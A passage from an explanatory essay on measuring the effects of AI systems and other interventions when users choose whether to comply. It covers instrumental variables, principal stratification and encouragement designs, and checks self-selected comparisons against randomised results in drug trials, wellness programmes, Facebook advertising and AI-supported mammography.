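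The ordinary regression does not use the lottery and gives a smaller estimate, 0.075. If the difference is real, comparing facilities by compliance would have understated the system's effect, but the standard errors are large enough that the difference could be due to chance.

### Splitting stores by predicted compliance

An evaluator can estimate separate effects for stores that comply a lot and stores that comply a little, as long as the split uses only information from before the draw. In the 40 stores, past sales provide such a split. Stores that sold 110 before the system arrived (H) turn out to follow 80% of the advice, and stores that sold 100 (L) follow 20%. The evaluator sorts both the stores with the system and the holdout stores by past sales, then compares the two within each sales group. This gives the correct effect for each group, 116 − 112 = 4 for the H stores and 101 − 100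 = 1 for the L stores.

Real predictors are less accurate. Suppose the evaluator's only predictor is store size, and three quarters of H stores and a quarter of L stores are large. The figures below use the sales by store size from the earlier adjustment example and assume a chain of 80 stores, so that the draw can split every type evenly.

| | With the recommender | Holdout | Difference | Compliance |
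|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large stores | 118.25 | 115 | 3.25 | 65% |
| Small stores | 98.75 | 97 | 1.75 | 35% |

The differences are the true effects on large and small stores. They are closer together than 4 and 1 because each group contains both kinds of store. Dividing each difference by its compliance gives 5 both times.

In this example, using actual compliance for the stores that have the system and predicted compliance for the holdout, which has no scores, reverses the effects on high and low compliers. The H stores with the system sell 116 and the large holdout stores sell 115, so the effect on high compliers appears to be 1. For low compliers, it appears to be 101 − 97 = 4.

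Ottoboni and Poulos (2019), in *Estimating population average treatment effects from experiments with noncompliance*, pair actual with predicted compliers in this way, but also adjust for recorded traits. They wanted to extend the results of a health insurance lottery in Oregon to a wider population. Fewer than a third of the people selected by the lottery enrolled, so they trained a model on the selected people to predict who in the other group would have enrolled. The model correctly classified about 70% of enrollees and about 70% of non-enrollees. In the chain, adjusting for size would mean comparing large stores that comply, which sell 120, with all large holdout stores, which sell 115. The estimated effect would be 5 when the true effect is 4, because the large stores that comply are better than large stores in general. The method is sound if the recorded traits capture everything that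 links compliance to the outcome. Sorting both groups by the same prediction doesn't need that assumption.

Whichever predictor an evaluator uses, the model should predict each store's compliance from data on other stores. A model fitted to a store's own score will sort the stores with the system more accurately than the holdout stores, so the groups formed from its predictions will no longer match between the two sets of stores.

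### Sorting stores by what they would have done

Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin set out principal stratification, a general framework for this kind of problem, in 2002. It sorts units by what they would do under each possible assignment, including the one they didn't get. An H store is one that *would* follow 80% of the advice if it had the system, whether or not it was assigned the system. The draw can't change a store's type, so comparing H stores with the system to H stores in the holdout is as fair as making the same comparison across all stores. In the simplest case, the strata are compliers, people who act as recommended whatever their assignment, and people who never do.

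The difficulty is that nobody can see which type a holdout store is. The evaluator can still narrow down the answer. Half the stores with the system are H stores, so about half of the holdout must be too. With the system, H stores sell 116 and L stores sell 101. The holdout averages 106. If the system adds *g* to an L store's sales, then the L stores in the holdout sell 101 − *g*, and the H stores there must sell

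2 × 106 − (101 − *g*) = 111 + *g*

The effect on H stores is therefore 116 − (111 + *g*) = 5 − *g*. The true value of *g* is 1, so the effect is 4. An evaluator who knew only that the system adds between 0 and 2 in L stores could conclude that it adds between 3 and 5 in H stores.

A common mistake is to define compliance by a cut-off when units below it are still affected by the system. Suppose the chain counts a store as complying if it follows more than half of the advice. Half of the stores with the system qualify, so the evaluator estimates that the system adds 2.5 / 0.5 = 5 to each complying store's sales, when the real figure is 4. The exclusion restriction now requires *g* to be zero, but each L store gains 1, which the ratio wrongly includes in the effect on H stores. Using the share of advice followed avoids the problem in this example because benefits rise in proportion to compliance.

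### An e-commerce platform with no lottery

When researchers have no lottery, they sometimes look for something else that led some sites to use a system and others not to. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, studied a leading Chinese e-commerce platform that in 2024 built generative AI into the software firms use to run their online shops. The tools write listings, edit product images and videos, suggest products and suppliers, and help with customer service. Every firm gets a free month, then pays 99 yuan (about $14) a month.

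The main design is a matched difference-in-differences, which pairs adopters with similar firms and compares changes in sales. Among firms with annual sales below 5 million yuan, adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6% and the number of orders by 47.0%, so the average order grew by about 3%.

Firms chose when to start, which is a serious problem for this estimate. A shop about to launch 50 new products needs 50 new listings, so it has a reason to try the AI that month, and the new products would have raised its sales anyway. Shops with similar pasts can still have different plans. Some of the supporting evidence is as consistent with this explanation as with a real effect. Adopters produced more product content and changed their listings more often, as a shop launching products would. They also spent less staff time per order, which could happen in any shop whose orders jump.

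The abstract reports that instrumental-variable estimates confirm the results, but it doesn't name the instrument. How much these estimates add depends on the exclusion restriction, which requires that the instrument affect sales only through adoption. A believable instrument is hard to find on this platform. Access can't be the instrument because every firm had it. Competitors' adoption could be one if it leads firms to adopt, but the competitors' AI may also take some of those firms' customers. The platform could promote the tools more heavily in some product categories, but it may also be promoting those categories to shoppers. Even small violations matter, because an instrument that raises adoption by 10 percentage points and raises sales by 1% through some other route adds about 10 percentage points to the estimated effect.

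An instrument also measures the effect only among firms whose use it changes, and those firms may be unusual. Barwick and colleagues cite an experiment by Otis and colleagues that gave entrepreneurs an AI business assistant. It helped strong performers and hurt weak ones, because the two groups acted on different parts of similar advice. On the Chinese platform, the smallest firms had the largest proportional gains.

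*Generative AI and Firm Productivity (2025)*, which shares two authors with the platform study, ran randomised experiments on generative AI tools in online retail and found effects on sales ranging from none to 16.3%. The experiments used a different platform and different tools, and a firm that adopts a whole suite may gain from several at once. But it would take nearly three tools as good as the best one, with their gains compounding, to reach the headline figure of 51.6%. The true effect on the Chinese platform is probably positive and well below that figure.

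Barwick and colleagues also checked whether adopters took sales from other firms, which would inflate the effect estimated by comparing the two groups. They found that existing firms' sales, the number of new firms and the number of new products all rose more in product categories where buyers and sellers had been poorly informed before. They conclude that AI enlarged these markets. The comparison across categories is better evidence of market growth than the firm-level comparison, but it assumes that the categories would otherwise have followed similar trends.

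### Randomising the prompt

The platform could have created a good instrument by showing a banner advertising the tools to a randomly chosen group of firms. This is an encouragement design, in which an organisation randomly chooses whom to encourage to use a system that is available to everyone. It suits cases where withholding the system is impractical or where, as Oprescu and colleagues point out, an experimenter can encourage a behaviour but can't compel it.

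Suppose all 40 stores have the recommender, and head office sends weekly reminders to a random half. Compliance rises by 10 percentage points in those stores and sales rise by 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. This estimate is less precise because the effect on sales is a fifth of the 2.5 that a holdout would show. Detecting it takes about 25 times as many stores, or 1,000 instead of 40.

A stronger push needs fewer stores but is more likely to affect sales directly. A day of training might raise compliance by 10 points and also add 0.5 to sales by making managers better at ordering, so the ratio would be 10. Zara's decision to show managers their own revenue from the previous year has the same weakness. Pressure can also distort the denominator. If the reminders also led managers to accept trivial recommendations, compliance might rise by 20 points for the same 0.5 in sales, and the ratio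 would fall to 2.5.

Oprescu and colleagues work out how to divide units between encouragement and no encouragement for the most precise estimate. Each group's share should be proportional to the standard deviation of its outcomes after subtracting the estimated effect of use. If that standard deviation for sales were twice as large among stores that got reminders, the chain should send reminders to two thirds of its stores. The standard deviations are unknown at the start, so the method estimates them as the experiment runs and adjusts the split.

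A reminder and a holdout can give different complier effects without either being wrong, because they change different decisions. In the earlier case, full compliance is worth 6 in an H store and 1 in an L store. If reminders work only on L managers and raise their compliance from 20% to 40%, sales in L stores rise by 0.2. Averaged across both kinds of store, compliance and sales each rise by 0.1, so the ratio is 1, compared with 5 from the lottery for the system itself. Hernán and colleagues' objection that nobody can identify the compliers in advance is weaker here, because the chain can send everyone the reminder and the people who respond will be the ones the experiment measured. If the reminders cost more than 0.2 a week for each L store, the chain should stop sending them.

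## Comparisons checked against a randomised answer

In the invented chain, subtracting the L stores' sales from the H stores' gives six times the true effect. To find out how large such errors are in practice, researchers need cases with both a self-selected comparison and a randomised one. Most of these cases come from medicine, workplace benefits and advertising. They are evidence about comparing people by what they chose to do, not about how well AI works. The last case, AI support for reading mammograms, involves a deployed AI system.

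### Heart patients who took their placebo

The Coronary Drug Project was an American trial of drugs for men who had survived a heart attack. Between 1966 and 1969, doctors at 53 centres randomly assigned men to a placebo or to one of five treatments, including clofibrate, a drug that changes blood fats. Neither the patients nor the doctors knew which treatment each man was getting. After five years, 20.0% of the men assigned to clofibrate and 20.9% of those assigned to the placebo had died, so the drug had no detectable effect on mortality.

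In 1980 the Coronary Drug Project's investigators split the men by whether they had taken at least 80% of their capsules. Clinic staff estimated this by questioning the men and counting returned capsules. About a third of the placebo group had taken less than 80%. *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2016) gives the original figures.

| Deaths within five years | Took under 80% | Took at least 80% | Gap in points |
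|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 28.2% | 15.1% | 13.1 |
| Placebo, adjusted | 25.8% | 16.4% | 9.4 |
| Clofibrate | 24.6% | 15.0% | 9.6 |
| Clofibrate, adjusted | 22.5% | 15.7% | 6.8 |

The gap in deaths between men who took their capsules properly and men who didn't was even larger in the placebo group than in the clofibrate group. An evaluator with only the clofibrate figures might have concluded that taking the drug properly cut the risk of death by more than a third. A placebo makes the "effect received" part of the gap zero, which leaves only selection, the difference between the kinds of people who do and don't take their capsules.

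Adjusting for 40 characteristics recorded at the start, such as age, smoking, blood pressure and earlier heart attacks, removed less than a third of the placebo gap. The trial had also already screened the men for adherence. Before the random draw, everyone took a placebo for two months, and only those who took at least 80% of it could join. A chain that piloted its recommender only with managers who had used similar software diligently could therefore still find large differences between those who kept following the advice and those who stopped.

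The same pattern appeared in the Aspirin Myocardial Infarction Study, according to the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*. Among people assigned to aspirin, 6.1% of those who took it reliably died, compared with 21.9% of those who did not. In the placebo group, the figures were 5.1% and 22.0%. Simpson, Eurich and colleagues combined studies of this kind in *A meta-analysis of the association between adherence to drug therapy and mortality* (2006) and found that good adherence was associated with 44% lower odds of death for placebos and 45% lower odds for drugs. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* notes that people who took their placebos reliably also had fewer car and workplace accidents, which suggests that adherence partly reflects how careful people are in general.

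The pattern has exceptions. In the Coronary Drug Project's high-dose oestrogen group, men who took their capsules did not clearly do better than men who didn't. The drug had serious side effects, and twice as many men stopped taking it as stopped taking the placebo. If the side effects made careful and careless men stop alike, the men who stopped would have differed less from those who continued. Adherence can also look bad when a drug is harmful. Simpson and colleagues found nearly three times the odds of death among people who took harmful drugs faithfully as among those who did not, though the margin of error was wide.

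### Closing the placebo gap 35 years later

For decades, researchers cited the 1980 result as proof that nobody could correct for adherence. Murray and Hernán reanalysed the data with newer methods. Since a placebo shouldn't affect mortality, a successful adjustment would leave almost no difference in mortality between placebo patients who adhered and those who didn't.

They first changed how the analysis treated missed clinic visits. The 1980 investigators had counted a man who missed a visit as having taken no capsules. But men who had missed their last visit died at 1.8 times the rate of the others, so some men ended up in the low-adherence group because they were dying. Murray and Hernán instead carried forward the man's adherence from his last visit, and dropped him from the analysis after a third missed visit in a row. A chain could make the same mistake with compliance logs. If a flooded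 store's manager doesn't open the recommender for a month, and the evaluator records 0% compliance, the store's poor results that month will make the advice look valuable.

They also adjusted for what happened to the men during the trial, such as new angina or heart failure. They used inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to men who did something unusual for their circumstances. Suppose ten men develop angina and only two of them keep taking their capsules. Each of the two counts as five men, so together they represent all ten. After weighting, angina is equally common among men who do and don't take their capsules.

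| Analysis of the placebo group | Gap in five-year mortality, in points |
|---|---|
| 1980 method repeated, no adjustment | 14.3 |
| 1980 method repeated, adjusted for starting characteristics | 10.9 |
| New treatment of missed visits, same adjustment | 7.0 |
| Also adjusted for changes during the trial | 2.5 |

The 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from −2.1 to 7.0, which includes zero but not the 9.4 that the investigators were left with in 1980. Both changes reduced the gap, which was 7.6 when Murray and Hernán adjusted for changes during the trial but still counted missed visits as zero adherence.

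*Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) compared men who always took at least 80% of their placebo with men who never did, and took account of when each man died. The main estimate was almost exactly zero, but its interval ran from −12.2 to 13.2. That range includes the original 13.1-point gap, so this analysis adds little to the first.

The re-analysis shows that adjustment can work, but under conditions that few organisations meet. Clinic staff examined these men every four months and recorded dozens of measurements each time. Murray and Hernán also knew the right answer, which an evaluator estimating a recommender's effect never does. The placebo check is only useful for outcomes that the placebo is unlikely to affect. Believing in a capsule is unlikely to prevent death, but it might relieve pain, and a dummy recommender might make managers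 pay more attention to their stock.

### Healthier employees join the wellness programme

Many American employers offer wellness programmes to cut medical costs by encouraging healthier habits. For *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019) designed a programme for a large employer in Illinois and randomly assigned eligibility and financial incentives among nearly 5,000 employees. Eligible employees could still decline to take part.

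The employees who took part already had lower medical spending and healthier habits in the year before the programme began, so comparing them with non-participants afterwards would have attributed those differences to the programme. Using the random assignment, Jones and colleagues found that the programme got more people to have health screenings, but they found no significant effect in the first year on total medical spending, health behaviours, productivity or self-reported health.

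Their confidence intervals also rule out 83% of earlier estimates of how such programmes affect medical spending and absence from work. Programmes and workforces differ, so self-selection may not explain all of that disagreement. It is still a likely cause, because comparing participants with non-participants at this employer would also have shown large savings.

A baseline check would have revealed the problem here, because the gap was visible a year early. That made it easier to detect than in the Coronary Drug Project, where part of the gap came from men falling ill during the trial.

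Jones and colleagues point out that the selection may benefit the employer. A wellness programme that attracts or keeps staff with low medical costs saves the employer money even if nobody's health improves. A chain might also gain if good managers prefer to work where there is a recommender. That would be a benefit of deployment, but it would come from hiring, so pushing existing managers to comply wouldn't increase it.

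### Advertisements on Facebook

Advertising provides many more cases where a comparison can be checked against a randomised answer. When an advertiser runs an experiment, Facebook randomly divides the target audience into a test group and a control group. Whenever the advertiser's ad would have appeared to someone in the control group, Facebook instead shows the ad that came second in the auction for that space. People in the test group can see the ad, but some never do, because they rarely log in or other advertisers outbid this one.

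This lets researchers imitate an advertiser who ran no experiment. They first ignore the control group and compare the people in the test group who saw the ad with those who didn't, adjusting for everything Facebook had recorded about them. They then use the control group to get the randomised estimate of the effect of assignment, and divide it by the share of the test group who saw the ad, as in the earlier holdout calculation, to get the effect on those who saw it. Both estimates cover the same campaign, people and weeks, so selection is the main reason they could differ.

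Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, compared non-experimental estimates with randomised results for 15 advertising campaigns from 2015. The non-experimental methods mostly overestimated the ads' effect and sometimes underestimated it significantly. In half of the campaigns, every method was wrong by a factor of about three. They also calculated that, in some campaigns, a missing variable would have had to explain more than all of the recorded variables combined to close the gap.

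Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested whether better data and modern machine learning would bring such comparisons closer to the randomised answer. They used 663 experiments with 1,673 outcomes and more than 5,000 characteristics of each user, including Facebook's own prediction of whether the person would respond to the ad. They tried two methods. Propensity score matching estimates each person's chance of seeing the ad and compares people whose chances were about the same. Double machine learning also predicts the outcome and corrects for errors that flexible prediction models tend to introduce.

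The table gives the median "lift", which is the rise in an outcome among people who saw the ad, as a percentage of what it would have been without the ad.

| Outcome | Randomised | Matching | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as adding a product to a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% |

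Matching gives about six times the randomised median for early steps, much like the unadjusted comparison in the 40 stores, and about 13 times for final steps.

An estimate counts as agreeing with the experiment if the difference between them was not statistically significant. By that test, matching agreed on 191 of the 1,673 outcomes (11%) and double machine learning on 415 (25%). These counts slightly overstate the methods' accuracy, because a very imprecise estimate would agree with almost any result.

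In roughly four fifths of cases, each adjustment method came closer to the experimental result than a raw comparison of people who did and didn't see the ad. In the rest, adjusting made the estimate worse or no better. Double machine learning removed at least 80% of the error in 20% of early-step outcomes, 42% of middle-step ones and 31% of final-step ones. Matching did so in at most 15% of outcomes of any type.

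A method can be accurate on average and still be far off for individual campaigns. For one group of final-step outcomes, the median lift was 29% in the experiments and 27% according to double machine learning. But a quarter of the double machine learning estimates were below −44%, which would mean the ad drove away nearly half of the customers or more, and another quarter were above 133%. An advertiser judging a single campaign gets only one of these estimates and can't tell whether it is accurate.

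The final version of the study (Gordon et al., 2023) reports a similar result. For final steps, double machine learning had a median error of 62 percentage points, while the median lift was 6%.

Gordon and colleagues think the problem is the data, since two quite different methods failed. Each time someone opens a page, Facebook runs a separate auction to decide whether they see an ad, using information it doesn't keep. Even with thousands of facts about each person, researchers can't tell why one person was shown the ad at that moment and a similar person wasn't.

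The methods did somewhat better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They also did better when few people would have responded without the ad. In that case there is little selection to remove, because even keen customers can't differ much from others in an outcome that rarely happens. If the 40 stores' recommender proposed a product that no manager would otherwise have stocked, comparing sales of that product would be safer than comparing total sales, although it might take sales from other products.

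The Facebook errors may be larger than a chain should expect, because the platform's algorithm targets likely buyers, while nobody assigns compliance to the stores most likely to grow. But a chain has only a few dozen facts about 40 stores, so it has much less data for adjustment.

### Radiologists who chose when to use AI

In Germany and Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram, and studies in both countries have tested AI support for this work. In the German study, PRAIM, 119 radiologists at 12 sites chose whether to use the AI. The Swedish study, MASAI, randomly assigned women to AI-supported or ordinary reading.

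| | PRAIM (Germany) | MASAI (Sweden) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided when to use AI | Radiologists | A random draw |
| Women screened | 463,094 | 105,934 |
| Ages | 50–69 | 40–74 |
| Role of the AI | Supported two readers | Scored each woman's risk, and only the highest-risk group got two readers |
| Rise in cancers detected | 17.6% | 29% |

The gain in cancer detection was larger in the randomised trial, MASAI, than in PRAIM. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that PRAIM detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. Radiologists recalled slightly fewer women for further tests when they used AI, and 17.9% of the recalled women had cancer, against 14.9% without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 29% increase in detection for MASAI and a 44% cut in radiologists'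 reading work. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* adds that false positives did not increase.

The 11-point difference between the two studies does not measure how much self-selection understated the German AI's effect. The confidence interval for the 17.6% runs from 5.7% to 30.8%, so chance alone could account for the difference. The studies also used different software in different ways. MASAI used Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*), while PRAIM used a product from the German company Vara. In MASAI the AI gave each woman a score from 1 to 10, and one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The Swedish study covered a wider age range, and the two countries'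 radiologists may have differed in how many cancers they found without AI.

Selection could have biased the German estimate in either direction. It would be too high if the best radiologists were the keenest on AI, and too low if radiologists used AI mainly for mammograms that already looked normal. If the German AI raised detection by 29%, the women whose radiologists used it would have had a detection rate of about 5.2 per 1,000 without it, compared with 5.7 in the comparison group. A difference that small is plausible, but the published rates can't show whether it existed. Randomly choosing which mammograms get AI support, at the same 12 sites and with the same software, would settle whether it did.

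Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good, because some would never have caused harm. MASAI's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) reported the final results in January. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). In groups of about 53,000 women, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93. The trial showed, as intended, that AI support was no worse than ordinary reading, but a difference of about 11 cancers is too small to establish that it was better.

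### When the self-selected answer came close

The mammography studies at least agree that AI support finds more cancers. One reason may be that radiologists decided when to use it, rather than the women or an algorithm looking for likely cancers. Their choices could still bias the result, but a radiologist's liking for a piece of software has no obvious link to whether the next woman has a tumour. In the other cases, the reason for taking part was closely tied to the outcome. Healthier employees joined the wellness programme, and Facebook showed ads to people it expected to buy. The store chain is closer to these cases than to the mammograms, because a store's compliance depends heavily on its manager, who also affects its sales.

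Detailed data corrected the comparison only in the Coronary Drug Project, where staff had repeatedly recorded the things that made men stop taking their capsules. Facebook had far more data, but it lacked the records that explained who saw an ad. A sound comparison depends on whether the evaluator has measured the reasons for compliance, and a chain rarely knows why a manager ignored the advice in a particular week.

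The raw comparisons overstated the effect, as anyone who knew how people came to take their capsules, join the programme or see the ad would have expected. The size of the error was much harder to predict, and after adjustment even its direction was uncertain. Double machine learning overestimated the ads' effect on average, yet it often found that effective ads reduced sales. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the true effect lies between zero and the adjusted estimate.

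A gap that remains after adjustment also doesn't show that a system worked. Mortality differed by 9.4 points between groups of men who had taken the same inert capsules, even after adjustment for 40 characteristics. Selection alone therefore produced a larger gap than the 3.3 points that remained between promptly confirmed and other sepsis alerts in the TREWS study. The patients and the adjustments were different, so this doesn't mean that the alert had no effect.
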